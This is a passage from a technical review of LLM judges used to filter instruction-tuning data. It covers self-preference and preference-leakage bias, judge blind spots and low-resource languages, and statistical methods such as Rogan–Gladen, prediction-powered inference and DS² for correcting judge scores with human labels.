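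The evidence for the explanations also differed between the two tasks. For the most predictable code, the average ratio among open judges was still 1.48, so predictability alone can't explain it. The ratio was 1.88 when judges recognized their own code and 0.72 when they did not, which fits the recognition account. On IFEval, the ratio was about 1 for the most predictable answers, and recognition made little difference (1.16 with recognition and 1.09 without).

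Qwen3-235B's ratio on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, fell from 1.12 to 0.95 when Pombal and colleagues compared it only with models of similar quality. This evidence is weaker because a panel of models, not software, supplied the reference verdicts.

More reasoning did not solve the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used low reasoning effort instead of the default setting, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. A larger share of its remaining mistakes seemed to benefit its own answers.

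### Judges related to the author

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a less direct connection, in which one language model writes training data for a second, and a judge related to the first evaluates the second. The judge may favour habits of style and format that the second model learned from the first model's data.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student trained on model i's data. The bias of judge i towards its own student is

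(WR(i, i) − A) / A, with A = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

The preference leakage score averages this bias over the two judges. If judge i gives its student a 60% win rate and judge j gives the same student 40%, then A is 50% and judge i's bias is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen2.5-14B as the student. Every high score involved Gemini, so using the same model as author and judge did not always produce a bias. The main experiment had no independent measure of which student was better, so the score shows only that two judges disagree in a way that favours their own students.

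Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the data, with Mistral students and GPT and Gemini models:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The author learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

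The judges were no better than chance at identifying their own students' text, so leakage does not require a judge to be able to name the author when asked. The text did contain traces of its source, because a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their format lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was lowest on questions with one definite answer, such as mathematics.

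### Qwen grading Qwen

GigaVerbo's response writers, judge and classifier are all Qwen models, and on complex tasks the judge graded its own text. The judge may therefore have favoured Qwen text, though no published test shows that it did. The IFEval results suggest that any such bias in grading instructions may be modest. Those results come from newer Qwen models and yes-or-no verdicts, so they are only a rough guide to a Qwen2.5 judge using a five-point scale.

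Qwen models wrote all the responses, so the judge could not favour Qwen text over a rival's, but a bias towards Qwen text could still distort the filtering. If the judge scored every response 0.3 points too high, the cut-off of 3.5 would in effect be 3.2, and more weak samples would pass. If it overrated its own responses more than those of the smaller models that did the simpler tasks, the filter would keep too many complex samples relative to simple ones. The classifier could also learn to treat Qwen style as a sign of quality.

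Corrêa and colleagues or anyone else with the data could test this by having people grade a few hundred Qwen responses and a few hundred responses from an unrelated model to the same instructions. The relevant quantity is

(judge − human, on Qwen text) − (judge − human, on other text)

where each term is an average difference in scores. A positive result would mean that the judge is more generous to Qwen text than people are, even after allowing for its general leniency and any real difference in quality.

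Preference leakage itself could appear later, during model evaluation. A model trained on GigaVerbo-v2 SFT learns from Qwen text, so a developer who used a Qwen judge to compare it with other models would almost repeat the setup that Li, Sun and colleagues tested.

### Problems the judge cannot solve

To reject a wrong answer, a judge has to find the mistake by solving the problem itself, checking each step or remembering the relevant fact. If it can do none of these, it can only go by signs such as clear writing, a confident tone and plausible steps, which a wrong answer can also have. Most judges should know that Brazil did not become independent in 1889, but far fewer will know when a small Brazilian town became a municipality, so a wrong date for the town could easily get a 5.

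Scores dropped sharply after Gao and colleagues added factual errors, which shows that judges penalise mistakes they detect. We can infer little from this about mistakes they cannot detect. Li, Liu and colleagues cite JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where even strong judges can score close to random guessing.

In the results from Pombal and colleagues, judge accuracy depended heavily on the task. On IFEval, judges were right on 81% to 91% of requirements, and Qwen3-4B did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy ranged from 46% for Gemma 3 4B to 97% for GPT-5. The programs passed roughly 73% of the tests, so a judge that approved everything would have scored about 73%, higher than Qwen3-4B (67%) or Qwen3-235B (65%). A developer who validated either judge on simple formatting instructions would greatly overestimate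 its ability to grade code.

Stronger models also made mistakes that were harder to judge. Across the twelve models, the correlation between how many tests a model's programs passed and how accurately judges graded its failures was −0.71. A filter may therefore miss many of a strong model's errors even if it removes most of a weak model's.

The problem is worse when the judge also wrote the answers. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers to problems it can solve and 80% of wrong answers to problems it can't. If it can solve 70% of the problems behind a set of wrong answers, it accepts

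0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%

of them. But a model's own wrong answers come mostly from problems it can't solve. If it can solve only 20% of those problems, it accepts

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 80% = 66%

The judge lets through twice as many errors in the second case, even though it is no more lenient. These rates are invented, but the same thing could happen with GigaVerbo's reasoning samples, which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both wrote and graded.

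A judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues examined 60 IFEval verdicts on requirements that every model had failed, so any approval was an error. Five judges from different families tended to approve the same failures, agreeing more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31). On LiveCodeBench, alpha was 0.15.

Judges can also overlook missing information. Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether judges noticed when an answer left out an important qualification. On their 245 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall but caught only 59% of omissions, 11 percentage points fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge with high overall accuracy may therefore be a poor choice for a rubric that requires complete answers.

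### Languages with less training text

Language models learn from much more English than Swahili or Luxembourgish, so a judge scoring text in those two languages may miss grammatical errors, misunderstand an instruction or lack facts that are common knowledge where the language is spoken.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small Qwen2.5 judge by damaging good answers, for example by changing numbers or dropping sentences, and asking which version was better. The judge was right 82% of the time in English, 84% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict only 48% of the time when the two answers swapped places. When the only damage was repeated sentences, the judge chose the damaged version in 3 English verdicts (8%) and 10 Hindi ones (25%). The poor Swahili results are a warning, but the experiment used only ten original texts per language, so the exact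 figures could easily change with more.

For the Luxembourgish dataset LuxIT, Valline and colleagues compared the judge's scores on 100 samples with those of their three native speakers:

| Quality | Same score | Cohen's kappa | Average human score | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 57% | 0.12 | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| Factual accuracy | 45% | −0.06 | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Instruction adherence | 83% | 0.22 | 2.93 | 2.80 |
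| Helpfulness | 51% | 0.08 | 2.29 | 2.74 |

Human raters scored 69% of the samples high enough to keep, whereas the judge kept 93% of the full dataset. Most of this difference comes from the helpfulness scores. The average and spread of the human scores imply that people gave about 28% of samples the lowest score for helpfulness. The judge gave that score to 246 of 245,624 samples, or 0.1%.

The judge's lack of Luxembourgish may not be why it scored helpfulness generously. Valline and colleagues did not repeat the comparison in English, where the same judge might be just as generous. The human graders also agreed poorly with one another, and on factual accuracy they agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Their kappa is low partly because they gave nearly every sample a 3 for accuracy and adherence. The comparison shows that this judge was a poor substitute for these graders, but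 not how much of the problem came from the language.

Portuguese has far more training text than Luxembourgish or Swahili, and in the test by Ali and colleagues, the GigaVerbo judge did about as well in Portuguese as in the average European language. But that test used translated English pages, so it could not show whether the judge notices unnatural Portuguese or a wrong statement about Brazilian law.

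## Correcting scores with a small human-labelled sample

A developer with human labels for a few hundred samples can use them to estimate what share of the whole dataset is good, or to decide which samples to keep. The Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference estimate the share and leave individual scores unchanged. Score maps and a method called DS² adjust individual scores, so they can change which samples the filter keeps. A developer can also leave the scores alone and use the labels to choose a better cut-off.

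### From the judge's acceptance rate to the share of good samples

Suppose a judge accepts a share p of a dataset, and the developer wants to know θ, the share that is good. The judge accepts good samples at a rate equal to its sensitivity. It accepts bad ones at a rate of 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

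Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in November 2025) applied it to language-model judges.

Take a judge that accepts 80% of a dataset, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The formula gives θ = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. For 1,000 samples, the numbers work out like this:

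| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 691 | 109 | 800 |
| Judge rejects | 36 | 164 | 200 |
| Total | 727 | 273 | 1,000 |

About 14% of the kept samples (109 of 800) are bad. The correction gives the number of bad samples but doesn't identify them, so the developer can't use it to clean the filtered dataset any further.

This judge's raw acceptance rate is higher than the true share of good samples when less than 89% of the dataset is good, because the bad samples the judge accepts outnumber the good ones it rejects. Above 89%, the acceptance rate is too low.

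The formula breaks down for a judge that can't tell good from bad. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts both kinds at the same rate, the denominator is zero, and p contains no information about θ. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in θ. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

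where n is the number of samples the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good samples in the calibration set. Grading more samples with the judge shrinks only the first term. With 200 randomly drawn human labels and a very large n, the estimate of 73% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. Their case is unusual because the judge accepts 30% of samples and has a specificity of 0.7, which makes the corrected share exactly zero. The lower half of the interval would be negative, so it is cut off. With the judge in the table above, an interval that narrow would take about 500 labels.

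### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's average over the whole dataset and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled samples:

estimate = mean(judge, all samples) − mean(judge − human, labelled samples)

If a judge accepts 80% of the dataset, and accepts 161 of the 200 labelled samples while people accept 146, it overestimates the acceptance rate by 15/200, or 7.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives an estimated human acceptance rate of 72.5%. The same formula works for scores from 1 to 5. If a judge averages 3.9 on the dataset and scores the labelled samples an average of 0.3 points higher than people do, the estimated human average for the dataset is 3.6.

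A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

estimate = mean(human, labelled) + λ × [mean(judge, all) − mean(judge, labelled)]

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge's scores out. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human labels, and is about 0.68 for the judge in the example.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods in January 2026. They proved that, in large samples with randomly drawn labels, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. Applying their formulas to the example, with 200 random labels and a much larger judged dataset, gives these 95% margins:

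| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±4.9 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge and counting the good samples among the 200 labelled by humans. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the fact that 73% of those randomly chosen samples were good, which prediction-powered inference does.

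The ordinary version can also be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. If 95% of the dataset were good, this judge would disagree with people on nearly 7% of samples, more than the 5% that are bad, and subtracting its errors would add more noise than it removed. PPI++ avoids this by choosing a smaller λ.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes (41 to 49 labels) as the calibration set. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the range from 0 to 1. The labels alone would have given intervals roughly 0.25 wide by the usual formula, so the judges added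 no precision.

### When a judge saves human labels

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a corrected judge is worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

where m is the number of labelled samples, N is the size of the dataset and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. In the example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels do the work of about 320. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The paper also recommends at least 30 human labels for each group being compared, and sets 15 as an absolute minimum.

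In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested whether labels are better spent calibrating a judge or measuring accuracy directly. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairings. Calibrating the judge needed fewer labels in only six pairings, and in none on a similar test with images. Using an accurate judge did not always save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct measurement. GPT-5.5's answers were mostly correct, so a judge could score well on them by accepting nearly everything. When GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it was right on 89% of answers, and calibrating it cut the number of labels needed by about a third.

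These results use a Rogan–Gladen type of correction, which understates how useful the judge could be. If the items for human labelling are sampled at random and λ is chosen well, PPI++ should do at least as well in large samples as measuring directly from the human labels.

A developer who wants to compare two datasets, or two models that wrote responses, needs to correct the judge's scores even if the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups that were equally good, where a standard test should falsely report a difference 5% of the time. With raw judge scores on numerical scales, false alarms were most common when agreement was high. For yes-or-no verdicts, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still produced a false alarm about 37% of the time. When a judge's scores have little random error, even a small bias towards one group looks statistically significant.

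In one simulated example, a judge that rewards length scored plain, shorter writing 0.08 points lower than the original on a 25-point scale, effectively a tie. After correction with 15 human labels for each version, the plain writing was ahead by 1.43 points. The judge's agreement with the human scores was 0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

### How the developer chose the labelled samples

Prediction-powered inference needs labelled samples that resemble the full dataset. Suppose the developer has an older calibration set that is half good and half bad, while the full dataset is 73% good. The judge would accept 67.5% of the calibration set, overstating the good share by 17.5 points. Subtracting this error from the judge's 80% acceptance rate on the full dataset gives 62.5%, about 10 points too low. Rogan–Gladen still gives 73%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same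 in both sets. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the dataset was 50% good and the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75% good.

Ignoring how many of the labelled samples are good makes a correction method less precise when those samples are chosen at random, but more robust to a change in the base rate.

That robustness is lost when developers choose samples for labelling by the judge's score, as they often do. Ali and colleagues, for example, took 100 documents at each level. If the developer in the example labels 100 accepted samples and 100 rejected ones, about 86 of the accepted and 18 of the rejected will be good. The sample contains too many rejections, which distorts both rates. Sensitivity appears to be 86/104, or 0.83, and specificity appears to be 0.86. With these rates, the formula gives a good share of 96%, when the true share is 73%.

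The remedy is to weight each group by its share of the dataset. The judge accepted 80% of samples, of which 86% are good, and rejected 20%, of which 18% are good:

0.80 × 0.864 + 0.20 × 0.182 = 0.727

With these weights the sampling causes no bias, and the developer doesn't need the Rogan–Gladen formula. But the developer has to record how many samples each group had and choose the ones to label at random within each group.

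The number of labels each group gets also affects precision. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated many audits of 200 labels. Dividing the labels equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 when dividing them in proportion to group size. Simple random sampling would have given about 2.8, so the equal split was worse than not grouping at all. This was because most answers fell in one high-confidence group, while the equal split put most of the labels in the other groups. An equal split is more useful for learning what each score means than for estimating an overall share.

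Weighting doesn't help if the judge makes different kinds of error in the two datasets. Pombal and colleagues found that a judge that is good at checking formatting may be poor at checking code, so error rates measured on one task can't safely be used to correct scores on another. GigaVerbo-v2 SFT covers twelve tasks, and its developers would want separate labels for at least the largest of them.

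### Mapping judge scores to human scores

A developer can correct individual scores by replacing each judge score with the average human score for the samples that received it. In a small calibration set, random variation can make this average fall as the judge score rises. Isotonic regression prevents this by fitting the human scores as closely as possible with corrected scores that never decrease as the judge score rises. If a judge score has a lower human average than the next lower judge score, the method merges the two levels and uses their combined average.

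Suppose people grade 200 samples:

| Judge score | Samples | Average human score | Mapped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 3.2 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 80 | 3.1 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 40 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

In this dataset, items the judge scored 4 have a lower average (3.1) than items it scored 3 (3.2), so both scores become the pooled average, (50 × 3.2 + 80 × 3.1) / 130 = 3.14. A cut-off of 3.5 keeps every 4 and 5 when applied to the raw scores, but only the 5s when applied to the mapped scores.

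A map like this never puts a lower-scored sample above a higher-scored one, so any cut-off on the mapped scores keeps the same samples as some cut-off on the judge's scores. Developers can use the map to decide where that cut-off should be. Separate maps for each task do more than set a single cut-off, because the same judge score can then be high enough for a translation sample but too low for a retrieval sample.

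Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a version that also accounts for response length. If people rate long answers lower than the judge does, a long answer that the judge scored 4 gets a lower corrected score than a short one with the same judge score, so the correction can change the order of samples.

They also test whether a map still works on new data. The developer labels a few new samples and calculates the average difference between the reference scores and the mapped scores, which should be close to zero. On answers to nearly 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, a map fitted to one model's answers passed this test for three other sources of answers. It failed for a model set up to be unhelpful, whose mapped scores were much too high. The reference scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how well a map would predict human scores.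 The average can also be near zero because errors in opposite directions cancel out, for example if code is scored too high and summaries too low.

Maps can also help with estimating averages. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge for which equal steps in score didn't match equal steps in true quality. Learning the expected true score separately for each judge score gave narrower intervals than fitting a straight line.

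### DS²: correcting scores without human labels

*Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) estimates a judge's mistakes from the judge's own scores. Its method, DS², converts each instruction-response pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then checks whether the judge gave similar scores to neighbouring samples.

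Let T_ij be the probability that the judge gives score j to a sample whose true score is i, and let p_i be the share of samples with true score i. If a sample and its two nearest neighbours have the same true score, and the judge's mistakes on them are independent, the probability of seeing scores a, b and c is

P(a, b, c) = Σ p_i × T_ia × T_ib × T_ic

summed over the possible true scores i. The developer counts how often each single score, pair and triple occurs in the data, and looks for the values of p and T that best reproduce those counts. If neighbours often get a 5 and a 3, for example, the judge must be confusing some true 5s with 3s or the reverse.

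The estimates then determine how many scores to change. Suppose the judge gives 10% of samples a 5, but only an estimated 8% deserve one, and the judge gives a 5 to 90% of those. Then 0.9 × 0.08 / 0.10, or 72%, of the judge's 5s are right, so DS² marks about 28% of them as suspect. It selects the samples whose scores agree least with their neighbours' scores and replaces each with the score best supported by the neighbours' scores. Because most samples score 3, this would lower many good samples to 3, so DS² also limits how many scores can change.

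The method depends on three assumptions:

1. Neighbouring samples have the same true score.
2. The judge's error rates depend only on the true score, not on anything else about the sample.
3. The judge's mistakes on neighbouring samples are independent.

The answer that dates Brazil's independence to 1889 is a problem for the first assumption, because a correct answer with the date 1822 would have almost the same embedding but deserve a higher score. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in wording can change whether an answer is correct. They argue that their scores also cover rarity and informativeness, and that a few neighbourhoods where the assumption fails have little effect on an average over the whole dataset. Both points are weaker for instruction adherence, where one wrong detail can decide the score.

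Systematic bias violates the other two assumptions. If a judge overrates every answer with bullet points, and such answers are near one another, their scores will be similar and DS² will not detect the error. The method is better suited to erratic scores than to a consistent preference for length, formatting or the judge's own text.

Pang and colleagues tested DS² on 300,000 samples from five public instruction datasets. They selected 10,000 by corrected score, preferring samples unlike their neighbours, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. These are the averages over five benchmarks:

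| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 300,000 samples | 57.7 |
| 10,000 random samples | 57.4 |
| 10,000 selected, GPT-4o-mini scores uncorrected | 60.2 |
| 10,000 selected, GPT-4o-mini scores corrected | 61.4 |

Correction added 1.2 points with GPT-4o-mini's scores, about a third of the gain over the full dataset. It added 1.0 point with Llama's scores and 0.4 with Mistral's. Most of the GPT-4o-mini gain came from one benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the result rose from 62.0 to 67.5. Results on two of the other four benchmarks fell slightly. With Mistral's scores, the mathematics result fell by 5 points after correction. The average gains are consistent but small, and higher benchmark results don't show that the corrected scores are closer to human ones.

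Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) later used the same correction in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* to divide a similar collection into high- and low-scoring samples. They describe the corrected scores as estimates, not verified quality labels. Collecting a hundred human labels would be a cheap way to check whether the correction had moved scores in the right direction.

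### Choosing a cut-off from human labels

With human labels in each range of scores, a developer can see what every possible cut-off would do. Suppose people label 100 samples in each of four ranges:

| Score range | Share of dataset | Share good |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 15% | 50% |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 45% | 85% |
| 4.5 and above | 30% | 97% |

Weighting each range by its share of the dataset gives the results of each cut-off:

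| Cut-off | Dataset kept | Kept samples that are good | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 90% | 83% | 97% |
| 3.5 | 75% | 90% | 88% |
| 4.5 | 30% | 97% | 38% |

Raising the cut-off from 3.5 to 4.5 removes most of the remaining bad samples, but also more than half of the remaining good ones.

To choose between cut-offs, the developer has to estimate how much harm a bad sample does. If training on one bad sample cancels the benefit of k good ones, a range is worth keeping when its share of good samples is above k / (k + 1). With k = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the developer should keep the range from 3.5 to 4.5 and drop the one below. With k = 9 the threshold is 90%, and only the range above 4.5 qualifies. The average quality above a cut-off can mislead, because 90% of all samples above 3.5 are good but only 85% of those between 3.5 and 4.5 are. Nobody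 knows k exactly, and the rule assumes that each sample helps or harms independently of the others.

If a developer tries many cut-offs and reports the best result on the same labels, the result will be slightly too good. The same happens if the developer adjusts the judge's prompt after reading cases where it disagreed with people. Arawjo therefore recommends tuning the judge on one set of labelled samples and measuring its errors on another.

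### A strict cut-off in practice

In *DKL* (September 2026), Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues tested ways to teach language models the contents of technical manuals. Some of the question-answer pairs in their test sets were vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without the manual, so they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct grade each pair from 1 to 10. The grade combined up to 3 points for accuracy, 2 for relevance, 2 for clarity and 3 for usefulness. They kept only the pairs that scored 10, which removed 26% of the pairs for one manual and 32% for the other.

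Separately, human experts had examined 50 pairs from each manual and marked 24 of the 100 as ill-formed. The filter removed 17 of those 24, or about 71%. With so few ill-formed pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 85%.

If the filter removed the same share of these 100 pairs as of the full test sets, it removed about 29, including 12 good ones. That would leave 64 good pairs and 7 ill-formed ones, lowering the ill-formed share from 24% to about 10% but losing one good pair in six. This is a reasonable trade for a test set, where a bad question distorts the results, but whether it is reasonable for training data would depend on k.

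The 7 remaining pairs all scored 10 out of 10, so no cut-off could have removed them. Improving on this result would take a better judge or more information in the prompt. The prompt contained only the question and its reference answer, so the judge couldn't check either against the manual.

### How many labels rare bad samples require

To estimate a specificity of 0.60 to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs about 92 bad samples. The number of random labels this takes depends on how common they are:

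| Share of dataset that is bad | Labels needed | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 340 | 6 hours |
| 5% | 1,800 | 31 hours |
| 1% | 9,200 | 154 hours |

Labelling more of the samples that the judge rejected finds bad ones faster, but mostly those it already caught. If 5% of a dataset is bad and the judge has the same error rates as before, 39% of the samples it rejects are bad, compared with only 2% of those it accepts. The bad samples it accepts are the mistakes that determine its specificity. Choi and colleagues don't count the labels needed to find bad samples, so even the six favourable pairings may save fewer labels than they appear to.

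Often the developer can avoid the problem by estimating how much of the filtered dataset is bad, instead of how well the judge catches bad samples. To do this, the developer labels a random sample of 300 kept items. In the example, about 6 or 7 would be bad, giving an estimate of 2% with a margin of error of less than 2 points. If all 300 were good, the developer could be 95% confident that less than 1% of the filtered dataset was bad.

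Anyone who downloads GigaVerbo-v2 SFT could make this check in about five hours. They would also need the samples the filter removed to find out how many of those were good.

### Mistakes in the human labels

All the methods that use human labels treat them as correct. Choi and colleagues work out what happens when they aren't. If people accept a share s of good samples and a share a of bad ones, the share they accept is

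r = s × θ + a × (1 − θ)

This is the same equation as for the judge, and the correction has the same form: θ = (r − a) / (s − a). Without this correction, Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference both estimate r, the share that people would accept, rather than θ, even with unlimited labels.

Human labelling errors may change r only slightly but change the judge's measured error rates a lot, especially when bad samples are rare. Suppose 95% of samples are good, and people reject 3% of the good ones and accept 10% of the bad ones. For every 1,000 samples, they label 45 bad samples and 28 or 29 good ones as bad, so nearly 40% of the "bad" samples in the calibration set are good. A judge with a specificity of 0.60 will correctly accept most of these mislabelled good samples, and the developer will count each one as a mistake. If people and the judge make their mistakes independently, the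 judge's measured specificity will be about 0.39. Shared mistakes would raise that figure.

To correct for human error, a developer needs to estimate s and a from a set of samples with more reliable labels, for example from experts who discuss each case. Estimating these rates adds further uncertainty. If each sample has only one label and the developer doesn't know how reliable the labellers are, the data generally can't determine the true share.

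When bad samples are rare, rechecking every sample labelled bad improves the labels with little extra work. In this example, it would cover only about 74 of 1,000 samples and catch most of the good ones labelled bad by mistake. Rechecking only the samples where the person and the judge disagreed biases the results in the judge's favour, because it removes human mistakes that counted against the judge but leaves the mistakes that both of them made.

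## Training a cheap classifier on the judge's scores

The developer trains the classifier on pairs of a text x and the judge's score s(x), usually without human labels. A developer who has a calibration set can use it before training, to map the judge's scores to human ones, or afterwards, to choose the cut-off.

### Drawing the samples to label

For their web corpus, Corrêa and colleagues drew 700,000 documents for the judge to score, sampling each source in proportion to its size. Such a sample resembles the corpus that the classifier will later score, but it may include very few examples of some scores. Three model cards (the notes developers publish alongside a model) give the judge's scores on samples kept back for testing: Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, and the *BERTimbau-large Edu Classifier* and *Qwen3-4B Instruct Quality Classifier* from Polygl0t, the name under which Corrêa's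 group publishes its models. The last of the three is the GigaVerbo instruction filter.

| Judge's score | FineWeb-Edu pages | Portuguese web pages | GigaVerbo instruction samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | not used | not used |
| 1 | 57% | 36% | 2% |
| 2 | 22% | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| 4 | 2% | 6% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.06% | 62% |

If the training samples had the same mix of scores, about 400 of the 680,000 pages used to train the Portuguese web classifier had a score of 5. Getting all 400 wrong would barely raise the classifier's average error.

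A developer can repeat the rare samples during training or give more weight to the classifier's errors on them. Both methods shift the predicted scores toward those of the rare samples. Suppose 100 texts look identical to the classifier, and the judge gave 90 of them a 3 and ten of them a 5. The best single prediction for all 100 is their average, 3.2. If the developer counts each 5 nine times, the average becomes 4.0, and all 100 texts pass a cut-off of 3.5, though the judge scored 90 of them below it. A developer who rebalances the training data should therefore choose the cut-off afterwards, on samples in their original proportions.

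Another option is to train a rough classifier, then have the judge grade more of the hard texts, those the classifier places near the cut-off. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, using classifiers that learn to tell curated text from random web pages, with no judge involved. They took the pages that a first classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which were mostly fluent but not very informative, and used them as the bad examples for a second classifier. The second classifier selected better training text in French and Spanish, but the gain in French was about 0.8 percentage points, no larger than the change from altering only the random seed.

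### From a text to a score

The developer starts from a model that already turns a text into a list of numbers h(x), and adds an output that combines them into one:

ŝ(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the predictions close to the judge's scores. The usual target is the mean squared error,

(1/n) Σ (s(xᵢ) − ŝ(xᵢ))²

The developer also has to decide whether to train the underlying model. Hugging Face froze Snowflake-arctic-embed, a model that turns texts into embeddings, and trained only the new output, making 20 passes over 450,000 pages. If an embedding has 768 numbers, an output like the one above has just 769 adjustable values. Freezing the model keeps the embeddings fixed, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them in every pass.

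For the GigaVerbo instruction filter, Corrêa and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-4B's four billion parameters except those in the embedding layer, which converts each token into numbers. They made two passes over the labelled samples at a learning rate of 0.00005, a sixth of Hugging Face's. A lower learning rate makes a model less likely to lose useful abilities while it learns the new task.

The two designs suit different kinds of quality. A page's topic and style usually indicate whether it is educational, and a general-purpose embedding records both. Adherence can depend on one detail, such as the year in the answer about Brazil's independence, which an output trained on frozen embeddings can hardly detect. A fully trained model can learn to detect such details, though it must also have learned the correct year. This is a reason to expect full training to work better for instruction data,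 but Corrêa and colleagues don't report results for a frozen version, so they don't show how much better.

The choice of base model also matters. Corrêa and colleagues tried seven Portuguese models on educational value. Macro F1 against the judge's scores ranged from 0.41 for the smallest model to 0.57 for BERTimbau-large, only slightly above the 0.54 of the base-sized BERTimbau. The gain from a larger model was also modest for OpenSQZ's *Qwen2.5 Text Quality Classifier*, which predicts quality from 0 to 1. Its mean squared error was 0.00226 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.00209 with 3 billion, so the typical error fell from about 0.048 to 0.046.

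A model can be unusable because its maximum input is too short. The Portuguese web classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, while the instruction classifier accepts 6,032. It needs the longer limit because a truncated response can look incomplete to a classifier, as it can to a judge.

### Why regression, and what it does to extreme scores

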